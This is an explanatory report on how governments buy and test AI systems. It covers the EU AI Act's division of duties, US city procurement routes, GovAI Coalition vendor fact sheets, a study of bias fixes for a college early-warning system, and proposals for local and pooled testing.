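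### Arguments about the split

The best argument for the AI Act's division of duties is that the provider and the city know different things. The provider knows how it trained the model, while the city knows who applies for housing support and what happens to those it refuses. The division is also efficient. If 200 cities buy the same system, one thorough test by the provider costs far less than 200 separate ones, and each city can concentrate on its own procedure.

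A system that works well on average can still work badly in one place. The provider tests it for its stated purpose and the city monitors it during use, but the Act does not clearly require anyone to test it on that city's own claims first. The American rules are stronger here because they make the agency responsible for testing before use. The EU could keep the provider's test and add a short local one, using a few hundred past claims, for any system that can stop a payment.

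There are also suppliers that are neither the provider nor the deployer, such as an integrator that connects the payroll feed to the benefits system. Its work may still cause a false match. The Act relies on written agreements to get information from such companies, whereas Reed and colleagues would give them duties of their own.

The rule on modifications could discourage repairs. Suppose the city finds that the system wrongly refuses seasonal workers' claims, and city staff could retrain it. If the retraining counts as a substantial modification, the city becomes the provider and must assess the whole system, so its lawyers may advise against retraining. There is a good reason for the rule, because retraining can introduce errors that the vendor had no chance to test for. The city can avoid the problem by requiring the vendor to retrain the system, which the model clauses allow if the errors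 exceed the limit in the contract. While it waits, the city should have caseworkers decide seasonal workers' claims without the system.

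## Cities and schools: what vendors disclose and what small buyers can test

The European city in the last example could fill in the blanks of a model contract before it paid €600,000. Smaller buyers often can't set terms this way. A town may join a contract that another government negotiated, or an employee may sign up for a tool with a city payment card and accept the terms on the screen.

### Four ways to acquire AI

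Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. All seven cities were already using AI they had bought, and five could not build their own. The researchers found the cities through personal contacts, and most interviewees came from the larger cities, so small towns are probably less prepared than the cities in the study.

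In a tender, the most formal route, the city publishes its requirements, staff score the bids, and the winner negotiates a contract. The city can ask about error rates at this stage, but it usually has to sign before it can use a product behind a paywall. Several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared.

In a cooperative contract, one government runs the tender and others "piggyback" on the result. This saves a lot of work, but the governments that join later rarely renegotiate. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, Kim and Kesari (2026) examined a 2023 dataset of more than 600 state AI contracts compiled by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group. More than four in five came through ValuePoint, a joint purchasing programme for the states. The average contract lasted seven years.

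Purchases below a price threshold can skip both the tender and the negotiation. One procurement director said her city uses price to identify its riskiest projects, but price is a poor guide to the risks of software. An employee could use a $90-a-month subscription to rank thousands of requests for housing repairs. Free and donated tools can also escape review, although one of the seven cities sends even donations through a central office.

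Cities also get AI through new features in software they already use, often when they renew a contract. A records system bought in 2020 may start scoring cases in 2026 without a new purchase for an official to review.

Kim and Kesari also classified 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. They counted 77% as boilerplate, 5.3% as transparency terms such as audit rights, 3.0% as cybersecurity and 2.4% as fairness and accountability, which includes bias testing. That last share is about 90 provisions, so more than half of the contracts must have had no such provision. These are state contracts, and city contracts may differ. The boilerplate includes indemnities, which affect who pays for losses.

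According to a summary in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that the AI systems governments buy effectively make policy, and that governments need more transparency to check whether the values in a design match the public's. When a school district buys software to identify pupils who may drop out, for example, someone has to decide whether missing a struggling pupil is worse than flagging one who is fine. Parents could object at a meeting if the school board made that choice, but the board may never discuss it if it arrives as a default setting. The argument is strongest for ready-made products like this one, and weaker for Michigan, where the agency supplied much of the bad policy itself.

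### The fact sheet and the standard contract

In 2023, staff in San José, California, found vendors hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data use. Other cities had the same trouble, and together they founded the GovAI Coalition, according to the coalition's *Government AI Coalition*. Kim and Kesari report that by June 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from 900 public agencies.

Vendors complete the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* by answering 23 open questions. They must describe the system's purpose, its default settings and how they trained it. As Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* shows, they must also explain how often they update the model and whether a customer can stay on the old version. They must name their performance measures, give current results and explain how the customer can monitor the system in use.

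A sample form from the City of San José includes useful answers about a product that sorts ten-second sound clips into categories. The form lists three scores for the product's performance and shows that most of the training clips contained voices or music. A buyer who wanted to detect breaking glass would know from this to test for that first.

The GovAI Coalition's Vendor Agreement is a set of standard terms that an agency can attach to a tender or contract. The coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes ten provisions, including ones on performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and auditing. The vendor must also supply a fact sheet and keep it up to date. Johnson and colleagues add that the vendor must plan for AI incidents, correct them, and give the agency a way to monitor and audit performance.

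The two documents work best together, because an accuracy figure on a voluntary form may be hard to enforce unless the contract makes it a warranty. But an agency that joins someone else's contract, or clicks to accept a vendor's terms, usually gets neither document. Most cities Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the terms they cared about most.

### What 39 vendors disclosed

Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 fact sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, including some that the public cannot see. Two researchers separately scored the sheets on four subjects (intended use and its limits, governance, training data, and testing), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, 2 partial disclosure, and 3 substantive disclosure. They also grouped the answers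 by recurring themes and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 earning a 3. On training data, 22 earned only a 1, including one that disclosed little more than that it used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten earned a 2, typically by naming a type of data, such as old permit files from local governments, without saying which governments.

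No vendor earned a 3 for testing. Twenty-one vendors gave no performance results (the paper elsewhere puts 22 in the lowest category), and 18 of those mentioned a measure but no number. Others gave a number without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None of the vendors had used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products on the same test. One vendor reported cutting report-writing time by 70% to 90%, but that figure does not measure whether the reports are accurate.

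The researchers did not score bias separately, but they found that vendors rarely reported tests that might have revealed it. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", an answer that the Court of Appeal had not accepted from South Wales Police. On governance, many vendors left fields blank, gave broken links or wrote that their policies were still in progress.

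Some officials read the forms to find a product that met a need. One cared only about how the software solved the problem, not how it worked. Others wanted evidence of quality. When the forms lacked it, they relied on general certificates, such as those for information security, which are little help in judging whether a model gives the right answer. The coalition mainly checks that the forms are complete, not that they are accurate.

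The forms were more useful as a source of follow-up questions. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". An official can then describe the use case and ask for results. Kuehnert and colleagues think the fact sheet's real value is in prompting such questions, and they advise the coalition not to certify products based on the forms alone.

These vendors had volunteered for a transparency scheme, so others may disclose even less. But the study measured what vendors volunteered on a form that competitors can read, and they might tell a customer more if the customer insists or signs a confidentiality agreement.

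### Why vendors withhold information

Vendors told the researchers that anything they write to a public agency can reach a competitor through freedom of information laws. One described its methods as "our edge". Small firms without compliance staff were especially cautious. Other vendors could not answer some questions because they had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into that model.

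These are good reasons to withhold prompts and training methods, but weaker ones for withholding error rates. If a vendor discloses that its chatbot got 62 of 500 benefit questions wrong, a competitor might quote the figure in sales pitches but would learn almost nothing about how to build a chatbot. A company that builds on another company's model can also test its own finished product without knowing how the other company trained the model.

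### Six fixes for an early warning system

Even a buyer who finds a bias may not be able to remove it. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested what a college could do after buying an early warning system, which flags students who may not finish their programme so that advisers can contact them.

A public college in Ontario supplied 168,550 records of first-semester students, spanning 15 years. The researchers could not experiment on the vendor's live system, so they built a replica with the same type of machine-learning model and tested it as a black box. They measured the results on 42,138 students whose records were not used in training. The live system's error rates may differ, and the findings come from only one college.

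The system can wrongly flag a student who would have finished anyway, which wastes an adviser's time and may discourage the student. It can also miss a struggling student. That student gets no letter and has no decision to appeal, so the public-law remedies available to a benefit claimant are of little use. The college may never discover the mistake unless it tests the system.

No fix can make every measure equal when groups succeed at different rates. Suppose 20 of 100 older students and 50 of 100 younger students are struggling. In both groups, the system flags 90% of struggling students and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It flags 26 older students, of whom 18 (69%) are struggling, and 50 younger students, of whom 45 (90%) are. The error rates are equal, but younger students are almost twice as likely to be flagged, and their flags are more likely to be correct.

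McConvey and colleagues tried six fixes that a college could apply without access to the model's internals. They applied each fix separately for gender and for residency. The table shows the percentage of struggling students that the system missed.

| Fix | Women | Men | Domestic students | International students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| One new threshold for everyone | 61% | 45% | 50% | 56% |
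| A separate correction for each group | 56% | 41% | 44% | 56% |
| Change borderline predictions according to group | 50% | 34% | 38% | 58% |
| Reverse predictions with a high "bias score" | 84% | 73% | 44% | 55% |
| Use a second model to replace biased predictions | 56% | 41% | 44% | 77% |
| Flag about half of every group | 12% | 12% | 16% | 9% |

Reversing predictions with a high bias score almost eliminated the gap between women and men in wrongful flags. It did this by predicting that nearly everyone would succeed, so it missed far more students who needed help. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" because the figures on the college's dashboard improve while students' situations stay the same or get worse.

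Two fixes widened a gap because the researchers' versions assumed that the smaller group was disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. The second model changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and made the system miss more of those who were struggling. A college that installed such a fix without checking the results might think it had helped international students.

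Flagging half of every group looked best in the table, but it wrongly flagged 41% of the women who went on to finish, up from 3%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have to contact about 100 people in the first weeks of term. The researchers consider this unworkable. That is probably true for personal meetings, but a college that only planned to email an offer of tutoring might accept it.

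The researchers conclude that students in the "unknown gender" category, which combines non-binary students with those whose gender the college did not know, fared worst. The unadjusted system wrongly flagged a third of those who went on to finish, compared with 3% of women and 7% of men. But the test included only 42 students in this category, of whom 18 finished, so the one-third figure comes from six students.

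The system also missed 67% of struggling students over 35, the highest miss rate of any group. Only the fix that flagged half of all students reduced this rate by much. This seems the more worrying result, because the college uses the system to find students who need help.

### Tests that don't need the code

McConvey and colleagues calculated these error rates from three pieces of information about each student: the system's prediction, the student's group and what eventually happened. A college already has the last two. It can get the predictions by running past cases through the product, then calculate the error rates in a spreadsheet. US federal policy relies on the same kind of test when a vendor withholds its model.

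The best test set is a full recent year of student records, which the vendor is unlikely to have trained on. Some students will have finished because an adviser helped them, which can make a correct warning look wrong.

A buyer can also copy a record, change one detail and see whether the prediction changes. If a different postcode turns a likely success into a likely failure, the college can ask the vendor why. If leaving a field blank has the same effect, the college has found a fault that may affect anyone with incomplete records. Staff can keep the test cases and run them again after every update.

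To test a chatbot, staff could give it 200 questions that residents often ask and check its answers against the rules. Johnson and colleagues heard about one recent chatbot purchase in which the city had never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor.

In a silent trial, the system makes predictions for a term, but nobody acts on them. This takes longer but also tests the live data.

Only the vendor or its suppliers can disclose details such as where the training data came from, whether it included the buyer's past cases, and what changed in an update. The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* separates these details from the agency's decision about whether to use AI. The agency assesses the purpose, law and ethics before procurement, then examines the vendor's training data, bias testing and security during procurement.

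The buyer usually also needs the vendor to fix the cause of an error. A college that discovers its system misses older students can call all of them or lower the threshold for flagging them, although treating age groups differently may raise legal problems. The college cannot retrain the model or change what it predicts. A right to test is much more useful if the contract also lets the buyer demand a repair or cancel.

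Because cities often sign before they can try a product, they should ask for a trial first or make the contract conditional on passing one. Kim and Kesari would also shorten contracts and apply the rule "no test, no renewal". A small town cannot demand everything, and Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic expectations about transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. But asking to run 500 old cases through a product is modest compared with asking for the training data.

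The town also needs to know which purchases deserve the effort. In San José, a privacy office approves low-risk requests quickly and reserves impact assessments, fact sheets and testing for high-risk ones. The office has no dedicated budget line. This screening works only if employees send the office their requests, including those for free tools.

### The case for testing together

A small buyer may not have enough cases to learn much about a small group. In the Ontario test, the system wrongly flagged six of 18 students, or 33%, but with so few students the true rate could plausibly be from 13% to 59%. If 20 colleges with similar numbers used the same product and pooled their results, they would have 360 such students. If 33% of those were wrongly flagged, the true rate could plausibly be from about 28% to 38%.

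Pooling also makes a proper test affordable. A town that pays $20,000 for a licence will not spend $60,000 testing the product, but 30 towns could pay $2,000 each. A vendor might prefer one shared test to 30 separate sets of questions, and would find it harder to turn away 30 customers than one.

American governments already have ways to share product testing. If the lead state in a cooperative contract negotiated a test and the right to share the results, every government that joined could benefit, just as they all now inherit the gaps in the contract. The GovAI Coalition created its vendor registry partly to let agencies share their experience of products. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend more such sharing, along with independent audits and trials in a controlled setting.

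Even then, a college with many students over 35 might get much worse results than the group as a whole. Before switching the system on, each member would still need to check that it had the tested version and settings, and run a few hundred of its own past cases through it.
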